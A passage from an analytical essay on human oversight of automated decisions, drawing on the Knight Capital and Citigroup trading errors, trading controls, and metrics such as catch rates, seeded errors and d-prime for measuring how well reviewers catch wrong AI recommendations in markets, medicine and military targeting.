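When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders long after it had filled those 212. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell.

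Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. This differed from alert fatigue in hospitals, because nobody had told the recipients that the emails mattered.

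Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

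Knight's final loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. A quicker human reaction would have saved a lot of money, but an automatic check could have acted within seconds. The SEC notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router has bought 2,000, software can stop the router without identifying the cause.

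Human review would have been most useful before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the server that had been missed and averted the failure. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its safeguards the year before, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that those worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

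### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 is closer to decision support, because a trader entered the order and had to confirm it before software carried it out. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK regulators that fined the bank, each published a detailed account in a *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. One of the tools for preparing baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system. The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

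The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on a missing data feed. The software had used −1 as the unit price, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. One warning should have given the value of the whole basket, but according to the PRA it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found.

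A second pop-up then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The first orders reached the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader had dismissed both pop-ups within 40 seconds. Reading all 711 warnings in that time would have required a pace of about 18 a second. The poor design of the first pop-up can't fully explain the mistake, because the second was short and showed a figure more than 3,000 times too large. A trader who has just checked the total and found the expected number may see a confirmation box as a formality.

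| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| Trader's cancellation at 09:10:30 | 42 | The unsold remainder | None |

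Automatic steps had stopped about 94% of the basket's value before the trader cancelled it, but the remaining $25 billion was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Part of the protection was luck, since seven orders failed only because of missing data and markets closed for a holiday.

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the order was cancelled. It would probably have sold far more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

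According to the FCA, either of two missing controls would have prevented the error. One was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013. The other was a hard block on orders too large compared with a share's usual trading volume. London had such a block for orders sent straight to an exchange, but not for those sent through the bank's algorithms.

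A third control was too loose. It suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised that limit from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The 5% limit would have suspended more of the orders.

### How long escalation took

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, Citigroup's software produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched them was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That desk didn't escalate the alerts. When share prices fell, its staff rang other trading desks and searched the news to find out why, without at first connecting the fall to their own bank.

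A separate team monitored trading for signs of disorder, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 34 minutes after the first alerts and 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake without help from either team. At 09:07, during a routine look at the desk's overall position, the trader saw a large and growing bet against European shares instead of the expected bet in their favor. Cancelling the order then took several attempts and more than three minutes.

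Citigroup already knew its alerts could be hard to use. In May 2018 its staff noticed a rejected order to buy shares and resubmitted part of it, but they didn't see the alert for the matching sale until the market had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring screen didn't rank alerts by size or link related orders, so staff worked through them in sequence. Citigroup then planned to rank alerts by value. In 2022 its screen showed that all 284 alerts came from one trader, which should have made the problem easier to spot.

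Citigroup added the missing block on basket value 11 days after the error. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

### Controls that replace individual review

EU rules list the main substitutes for individual review, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires trading firms to block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes before they reach the market. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat an action. Once the algorithm reaches that limit, the system must shut down until a designated person turns it back on, a kind of control that could have stopped Knight's router.

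A firm may submit an order that its own limits have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and only after the risk department has verified the request and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, by contrast, the person who made the mistake could override hundreds of soft warnings without anyone else's approval.

Size limits have to allow the largest legitimate order. Citigroup's new block stops any basket worth more than $4 billion, so it would catch a repeat of the $444 billion error but not a trader typing $580 million instead of $58 million. A soft warning is still useful for such a tenfold mistake, provided the trader sees one clear warning and not several hundred.

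The same EU regulation requires a kill switch, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and it helps only if someone knows when to use it. Knight had given its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Firms must also generate alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. A parallel EU regulation sets the same limit for exchanges. At Knight's average pace, five seconds would have accounted for about 7,400 trades and less than $1 million of the eventual loss. But the limit applies only to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", with no specific time limit. Citigroup's first alerts probably met the five-second standard, since all 284 appeared within about six seconds as the orders arrived, but their speed didn't change the outcome.

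Exchanges have their own safeguard, which is to pause trading when prices move too sharply. This works even if nobody knows the cause, but only after the price has moved. During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the price of a major share-index future recovered after a five-second halt. No one could have investigated the cause in that time, but traders and their software could place new orders.

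Speed bumps and batch auctions are meant to reduce the advantage of being first. One kind of speed bump briefly delays orders that accept a quoted price but not cancellations, so a market maker can withdraw an outdated offer. But the market maker can also withdraw an offer that an ordinary investor is trying to accept. Aquilina and colleagues list five proposals for speed bumps between 2015 and 2019 and note that regulators had not reached a broad consensus on what to do about the race to trade first.

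In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time and then executes them together at a single price. Budish and colleagues suggest holding one every tenth of a second. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival would have an advantage only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time between auctions. Otherwise both orders would enter the same auction, and the firms would have to compete on price. The 17% saving is an estimate of what investors would gain from removing the races, not a result from an exchange that has done so. Exchanges sell fast connections and data, which gives them a financial reason to keep the present system.

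In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching should also make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer at each price. Batching would not have fixed Knight's router, which could still have sent mistaken orders to 27,000 auctions in 45 minutes.

| Control | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price and size | Orders far outside the normal range | Wrong orders that look normal |
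| Limits on repetition | Software stuck in a loop | A single large mistake |
| Kill switch | Orders not yet executed | Completed trades and unnoticed errors |
| Real-time alerts | Nothing unless someone responds | Problems that filters hide |
| Trading pause | More trading after a sharp price move | Losses before the pause |
| Speed bump or batch auction | Much of the profit from tiny speed advantages | Faulty orders |

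### What changed in 2026

European supervisors returned to these controls after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets during Citigroup's mistaken sale. In 2024 they examined how firms limit orders before sending them. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which is not binding and does not change existing law. ESMA reports that most firms had built such limits into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks.

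ESMA considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading, and bound by the rules for it, even if a trader must authorise orders before they go to the market. Its reason is that an algorithm has still determined part of the order, such as its price, timing or size. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

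This position is stricter than that of the US commanders who answer concerns about AI targeting by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. In European markets, a firm must test its software and limit its orders even if someone approves those orders. But the guidance doesn't set a minimum time for that approval, so it doesn't by itself improve the trader's review.

ESMA warns that many small adjustments can together change an algorithm's behaviour without anyone retesting it. It suggests that firms consider a new test when, for example, they change risk thresholds or retrain a machine-learning component. Citigroup's move from 5% to 15% was a change to a risk threshold that deserved review.

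### Which controls would work in targeting and medicine

Trading errors are unusually easy to recover from. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake but lost only $48 million, about 3%, because it could buy shares back. A kill switch is valuable in trading because stopping a faulty system after the first thousand trades avoids most of the damage. In military targeting, the first wrong strike may kill a hundred people, and preventing a second can't undo those deaths. Medicine falls in between, because a doctor can stop an unnecessary course of antibiotics after one dose but can't always reverse an overdose.

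Controls that act beforehand are therefore the best candidates for use outside trading. Hospital software can refuse a dose ten times the safe maximum, as bank software can refuse a $444 billion basket. Targeting software could refuse to send forward any building on a no-strike list, or any entry whose evidence is older than a set age. Exceptions could require a second person's authorisation, as blocked trades do. In Minab, such a block would have forced commanders either to deal with each warning about old data or to authorise a general exception openly.

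But automatic limits work best on errors that look abnormal. Citigroup's order was thousands of times too large, which software could detect from the number alone. A database entry that describes a school as part of a naval base, however, may have plausible values in every field. If someone recently reviewed the entry without comparing images, even an age limit may not catch it. Catching the error requires new evidence about the building, which limits on size or repetition can't provide.

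Alerts and repetition limits could help a headquarters notice when its process has gone wrong. For example, software could pause approvals if one officer accepts 50 recommendations in a row within a few minutes. The officer might have been right every time, so the pause should lead to a check, not an accusation. As at Citigroup, someone has to be responsible for responding, including on holidays.

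Trading pauses are harder to apply to military and medical decisions. When an exchange halts trading, it stops every competitor at once, so none falls behind the others. A commander who pauses alone gives the enemy time to move or attack, though this matters much less when the target is a building. In medicine, the harm from pausing depends on whether the patient is getting worse.

Batch auctions need an exchange that all competitors have to use. Hospitals don't need an equivalent, because they aren't racing each other. Military forces compete on speed, and two sides that each halve their decision times may both lose time for review without either gaining an advantage. They have no equivalent of an exchange operator to impose a common delay, so they would have to agree on one and find a way to check that the other side was keeping to it.

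## What to measure alongside speed

An organisation relies on its reviewers to catch wrong recommendations that look ordinary, because automatic limits that can stop a $444 billion basket of shares can't detect them. It therefore needs to know what proportion of these errors its reviewers catch and whether that proportion falls as decisions get faster.

The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, but on its own it doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations and accept 98% of them. The first team's system was wrong 20 times, and its reviewers rejected exactly those 20 recommendations. The second team's system was wrong 100 times. Its reviewers sent back 20 cases with missing paperwork and approved the rest unread, so they stopped about two errors by luck and let about 98 through.

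Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). That could reflect well-placed trust or a lack of independent judgement, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

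If an organisation also knows how often its system is wrong, it can calculate the largest share of errors its reviewers could have caught. The second team rejected 2% of recommendations and its system was wrong 10% of the time, so the team can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, recommends comparing these two rates. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rejection rate doesn't prove that review is good. Reviewers may be rejecting good advice.

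### Sorting decisions by whether the advice was right

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Failure it can reveal | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations detected before action ÷ wrong recommendations shown | Seeded errors, or experts' verdicts on a random sample | Reviewers don't notice errors | Seed only easy errors, or flag everything |
| Overreliance | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations shown | The same, plus the final decision | Errors go through, even if someone noticed them | Reject anything doubtful |
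| Wrongful rejection, or underreliance | Right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations shown | Known good cases, or experts' verdicts | Reviewers discard good advice | Accept everything |
| Appropriateness of overrides | Rejections that experts judge correct ÷ all rejections they judge | Experts who see the original evidence but not the outcome | Reviewers reject advice for bad reasons | Reject only the most obvious errors |

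The catch rate and overreliance normally add up to 100%, except when reviewers notice an error and accept it anyway, a problem the catch rate alone would miss. Reviewers may do this if their managers discourage overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm that decided how much support each jobseeker received, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

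Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 75 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. The catch rate is 75%, overreliance is 25% and wrongful rejection is 10%. Of the 165 rejections, 75, or 45%, are appropriate. If a better version of the system makes only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers reject wrong and right ones at the same rates as before, they reject 15 wrong recommendations and 98 right ones. The share of appropriate rejections falls to 13%, and a manager who saw only that figure would think the reviewers had got worse.

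It also helps to know what reviewers changed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and AI agents, has reviewers log why they made a change and whether they kept the underlying decision. If one insurance clerk rewrites a badly worded letter and another reverses the decision on a claim, both have overridden a recommendation, but only the second thought the decision was wrong.

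Combining all these figures into one score can hide the failure that matters most. An experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which is how often people followed correct AI advice and overrode wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised it by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain therefore came from people following more of the correct advice, and they still accepted about 60% of the errors.

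### Time, evidence and unflagged cases

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Failure it can reveal | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review time by correctness | Median time on wrong recommendations, compared with median time on right ones | Review times for seeded or audited cases | Reviewers treat every case alike | Leave a file open without reading it |
| Age of the evidence | Time of the decision − time of the latest observation of each key fact | Capture times from cameras, sensors or laboratories | Fast decisions based on old information | Update a record's date without new evidence |
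| Time to detect and reverse an error | Time of detection − time of action, then time of reversal − time of detection | Incident logs and drills | Slow discovery or slow correction | Stop looking for errors |
| Errors among unflagged cases | Share of errors in a random sample × number of unflagged cases | Full review of the sample | The software misses cases that nobody then examines | Choose easy cases for the sample |

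Reviewers who examine the evidence will usually spend longer on a wrong recommendation, because something in the file doesn't fit. But they can reject an obvious error faster than they can approve a good case, so an organisation should look at review times separately for the errors reviewers caught and the errors they missed. A reviewer who approved an error after four seconds probably didn't look at the evidence. If the approval took four minutes, the file may have been misleading, although a long review time, like dwell time in hospitals, doesn't prove that the reviewer was reading.

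The age of the evidence should be the age of the least recently confirmed fact the decision depends on. If a drone confirmed a building's location yesterday but nobody has checked what the building is used for in seven years, the evidence is seven years old. Averaging the two dates, or using the date the file was last edited, would hide the kind of failure that occurred at Minab.

The time taken to detect an error and the time taken to reverse it should be measured separately because delays in each have different remedies. Citigroup's trader took about ten minutes to notice the mistaken sale and more than three minutes to cancel it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents, also suggests measuring the effects that remain after a system has been restored. In targeting, these would include the deaths caused by the strike.

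Detection times can improve simply because an organisation finds fewer of its errors. Suppose staff discover five errors within a day and an audit finds another five after a month. If the organisation cancels the audit, its median detection time will fall to less than a day because nobody finds the other five.

The last measure covers people whose cases never reach a reviewer. Suppose software flags 1,000 of 50,000 cases, and experts examine a random 500 of the other 49,000 and find two that the software should have flagged. The best estimate is 196 missed cases, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 700. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. It also warns that a sample usually finds errors after the harm is done, and doesn't help people whose cases aren't in it.

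### What 60 seeded errors can show

Most of these measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong. An organisation can deliberately place recommendations it knows are wrong in the workflow, and these are called seeded errors. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. With four times as many seeded errors (240) and the same catch rate, the interval would be 69% to 80%, about half as wide.

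If the catch rate fell from 75% to 65% the next month, again with 60 tests, the drop could easily be due to chance. An organisation that wants to detect a ten-point fall therefore needs several hundred tests or several months of results.

The catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since reviewers could score 100% by flagging everything. The remedy is to mix in known good cases and count how many of them reviewers flag. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's skill at telling two things apart from their readiness to say "yes".

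Call the catch rate *H* and the share of good cases wrongly flagged *F*. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

- Sensitivity, or d-prime = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

With *H* at 75% and *F* at 10%, d-prime is 0.67 + 1.28, or about 1.96. A reviewer who flags cases at random has a d-prime of zero. The criterion is 0.30, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

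| Reviewer | Catch rate | Good cases wrongly flagged | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Equally skilled, readier to flag | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Equally skilled, less ready to flag | 50% | 2.5% | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| Less skilled | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

The first three reviewers are equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, although their catch rates range from 50% to 90%. A manager could raise the third reviewer's catch rate by asking for more caution, but the fourth needs better evidence, more training or more time.

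In the example where 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, moving from the first row to the more cautious second row catches 15 more errors but rejects 135 more good recommendations, or nine for every extra error caught. The extra caution is worthwhile only if approving a wrong recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for reporting the criterion, because accuracy and agreement can stay the same while people start to demand less evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction in terms of payoffs. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker on the same task, and separates what they lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart. The second loss may well be harder to reduce. Schoeffer, Jakubik and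 colleagues (2025) write that people often can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, and that explanations have rarely helped as much as expected.

The d-prime formula assumes that the evidence for good and bad cases follows bell curves of equal width, which real evidence may not. It also fails if reviewers catch every seeded error, because *z*(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could identify AI teammates, avoids this by adding half a case to the number detected and one to the total. The precision of d-prime also depends on the number of cases. With 60 seeded errors and 200 known good cases, the 95% interval for a d-prime of 1.96 runs from about 1.5 to 2.4.

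### Fictional bombs at airports

Airports have been seeding errors for more than two decades. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was preparing to introduce the system, which officials said would make screeners more diligent and record their responses.

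The software typically adds a fictional item to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

The best evidence on how well this works as a measurement comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The paper compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But the screeners as a group found only 79% of the real items, which was lower than their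 detection rate for fictional ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking changes than for estimating how many real bombs would get through.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many fictional threats a screener must be tested on for a fair score. About 100 threats gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck. That is enough for a first indication, but decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average.

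The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test with reliability *r* will have reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) if it is made *k* times as long. Suppose 20 reviewers share 60 seeded errors a month, so each sees 18 in half a year. If the airport's figures carried over, each reviewer's score would have a reliability of about 0.3. An organisation of that size can use seeded errors to judge its process, but shouldn't use them to rank or punish staff.

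At the airport, scores rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum, which made it harder to tell them apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, and the data can't separate the two. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

Fictional threats may also improve the performance they are used to measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and a screener may never see a real bomb. Regular fictional threats keep screeners looking and give them feedback. The measured catch rate therefore applies to a workplace with regular tests, and may not hold in one without them.

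The data can also show the effects of workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect a smaller share of threats after ten minutes, and the decline sped up as the shift went on. A hospital or headquarters could likewise compare catch rates for long and short queues without running a separate experiment.

Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d-prime because they had no false-alarm rate. The airport's system counted rejected bags only in total, and many of those contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. An organisation starting now should log its known good cases from the first day.

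### When reviewers recognise a test

Suppose reviewers recognise 20 of 60 seeded errors as tests and catch all 20, but catch only 25 of the other 40. The recorded catch rate is 75%, while the rate for errors they did not recognise as tests is 62.5%.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that about a third of the fictional threats inserted into X-ray images looked unrealistic in some way. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same team, measured how such flaws affected detection, using 83 screeners and 600 images. Items at odd angles were easier to spot, but the researchers estimate that removing this clue would raise the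 airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The clues were much more common among loose items in a tray than in packed bags, so many can be avoided by choosing where to insert the threats.

A false entry in a target file or a patient's chart is harder to make convincing than a picture of a gun. Researchers who plant errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers have faced the same problem. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that the first set of planted errors was so basic that AI models found them all. Making good ones required deleting text as well as adding mistakes, such as deleting the sentence that explained how a key quantity was calculated. The equivalent in targeting would be a file with its most recent satellite image removed, an omission a careful officer should notice.

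The mix of easy and hard errors matters as much as their realism. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors at three levels of severity and includes clean copies to count false alarms, but warns that the planted errors may not match natural ones. Suppose the 45 catches out of 60 were 19 of 20 blatant errors, 15 of 20 clear ones and 11 of 20 subtle ones. If 80% of real errors are subtle and the rest are evenly split between blatant and clear, the expected catch rate for real errors is 61%, compared with 75% in the test.

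Someone should also check that each seeded error is a real error. For *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers compared the original and altered versions of an experiment before learning what the flaw was, then judged whether the flaw was fair and consequential. Without this check, anyone who rightly accepts a harmless change would be counted as having missed an error.

The answers must also stay secret. The trial in *CrossAudit* (2026) could no longer claim to be blind because anyone could work out the answer key from the public program that generated the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends treating test cases as sensitive and changing them regularly. Independently re-examining some real approvals provides a further check, as covert tests do at airports. If reviewers catch 75% of seeded errors but the re-examination suggests they catch 40% of natural ones, the seeded errors are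 too easy.

### Keeping seeded cases from causing harm

In the airport test, missing a fictional bomb is harmless because nothing has been added to the real bag. In targeting or medicine, someone who misses a seeded error approves a strike or a dose, so there has to be a barrier between approval and action that doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

To keep seeded cases from being carried out, the release system can require a code that every real case gets and no seeded case does. A fault then stops real orders, which staff will notice immediately, and can't release a false one. This is safer than giving the system a list of seeded cases to block, because if the list fails to load, the system will treat every case as real. Staff should test the code requirement before each new batch.

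Seeded cases can also mislead people other than the reviewer. A second unit might see a false target on a shared map and attack it under its own authority, or a nurse might read a false allergy in a real patient's chart. The software should keep seeded cases off shared displays, use fictional patients and identify each case as a test as soon as the reviewer has decided. It should also leave these cases out of the latency figures, so that reviewers aren't penalized for examining them carefully.

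For lethal decisions, even a small chance of failure may be too much, so a headquarters could put its seeded errors into a separate copy of the system and replay a past day's workload at its original speed. Officers would probably be more careful than usual because they would know it was an exercise, so the result would be closer to a best case than to an average. It would still be useful, because officers who miss half of the errors in an exercise are unlikely to do better on a real day.

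Hospitals face a milder version of this choice. They can pause the tests when the queue is long to avoid delaying urgent patients, but then the catch rate covers only quiet periods, when reviewers have the most time.

### Proposals since 2023

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed judging people by what they do when they disagree with the AI. A person answers first, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two measures as formulas:

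- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong and switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right and resisted the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the AI corrects a person's mistake in 42 of 60 possible cases (70%), and the person resists the AI's mistakes in 24 of 40 (60%). Unlike a catch rate, neither score counts cases where the AI's advice matched what the person already thought. Both are needed because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples scored higher on the first measure than people who saw other explanations, but lower on the second.

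Neither of the two newer measures counts cases where the person and the AI are both wrong at the start. These cases are among the most dangerous, such as when an officer mistakes a school for a barracks and the software agrees. Catch rate and overreliance do include them. The newer measures also require the person to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, which takes time, and in many workplaces the recommendation comes first.

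Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance on AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used plain over- and underreliance, ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the AI's influence on the final decision was helpful or harmful. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so it is uncertain how well the measures work with professionals.

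A broader question in work on human oversight is whether the reviewer was in a position to help at all. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, which the EDPS adopts: the overseer needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act and intentions that fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, did not meet the last condition. Staff could have stopped wrong notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

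An auditor can check such conditions against a list or test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its reviewers miss most errors. Experiments provide real evidence but need expertise and money, and their results may not apply elsewhere. Seeded errors partly address these problems because they test the organisation's own reviewers during ordinary work.

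*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. A catch rate measures only the second. Measuring the third requires comparing the team with the AI alone and with people alone, because a team that catches 75% of the AI's errors could still do worse than the AI alone if it also rejects enough good advice. Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate oversight as an open problem.

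*Builder, Defender, Breaker* comes closest to a practical list of measures. They include the share of deliberately planted faults that are caught, review time compared with the time available, and the time needed to halt a system in a drill. The paper also suggests periodically testing reviewers without the AI to see whether they are losing the skill to do the task. It reports no experiment, so the list is untested.

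*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, treats speed as a decisive military advantage but also recommends measuring decision quality. Annett uses "quality" mainly to mean control over escalation and influence on the enemy's behaviour, so a headquarters would still need a separate measure of whether it chose the right targets.

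### An example scorecard

The scorecard below is for a hypothetical headquarters in the month before and the month after it introduced faster software. In both months 10% of the recommendations were wrong, and staff tested the reviewers with 60 seeded errors and 200 known good cases.

| Measure | Before | After | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median decision latency | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | Decisions are much faster |
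| Agreement rate | 84% | 91% | Unclear on its own |
| Catch rate (95% interval) | 75% (63–84%) | 55% (42–67%) | Reviewers miss more errors |
| Overreliance | 25% | 45% | More errors go through |
| Wrongful rejection | 10% | 4% | Reviewers discard less good advice |
| d-prime | 1.96 | 1.88 | Skill is about the same |
| Criterion | 0.30 | 0.81 | Reviewers are less ready to flag |
| Appropriate rejections | 45% | 60% | Reviewers reject only the clearer errors |
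| Median review time, wrong and right advice | 150 and 90 seconds | 42 and 40 seconds | Reviewers now treat cases alike |
| Median age of the oldest key fact | 20 days | 20 days | The evidence is no fresher |
| Median time to detect an error, then reverse it | 6 hours, 1 hour | 9 hours, 1 hour | Errors last longer |
| Errors in 500 unflagged cases | 2 | 3 | Too few to show a change |

For every 1,000 recommendations, reviewers now let 45 errors through instead of 25, but wrongly reject 36 good recommendations instead of 90. A commander who saw only latency, agreement and appropriate rejections would miss the increase in approved errors and think that everything had improved. Leaving aside the value of the time saved, the new arrangement is better only if approving a wrong target does less than 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

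## How to set limits on speed

The headquarters in that scorecard saved 28 minutes per decision and let 20 more errors through in every 1,000 recommendations. To judge whether that is a good trade, it has to estimate the harm from delay and the harm from error on the same scale. It can then also work out how long a review should last, instead of making it as short as possible.

### Pricing delay and error

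Suppose a reviewer spends *t* seconds on each recommendation. The average loss per case is:

- Loss = *c* × *t* + *p* × *m*(*t*) × *C*

Here *c* is the cost of a second's delay, *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *m*(*t*) is the chance that the reviewer misses an error after *t* seconds, and *C* is the cost of acting on an error.

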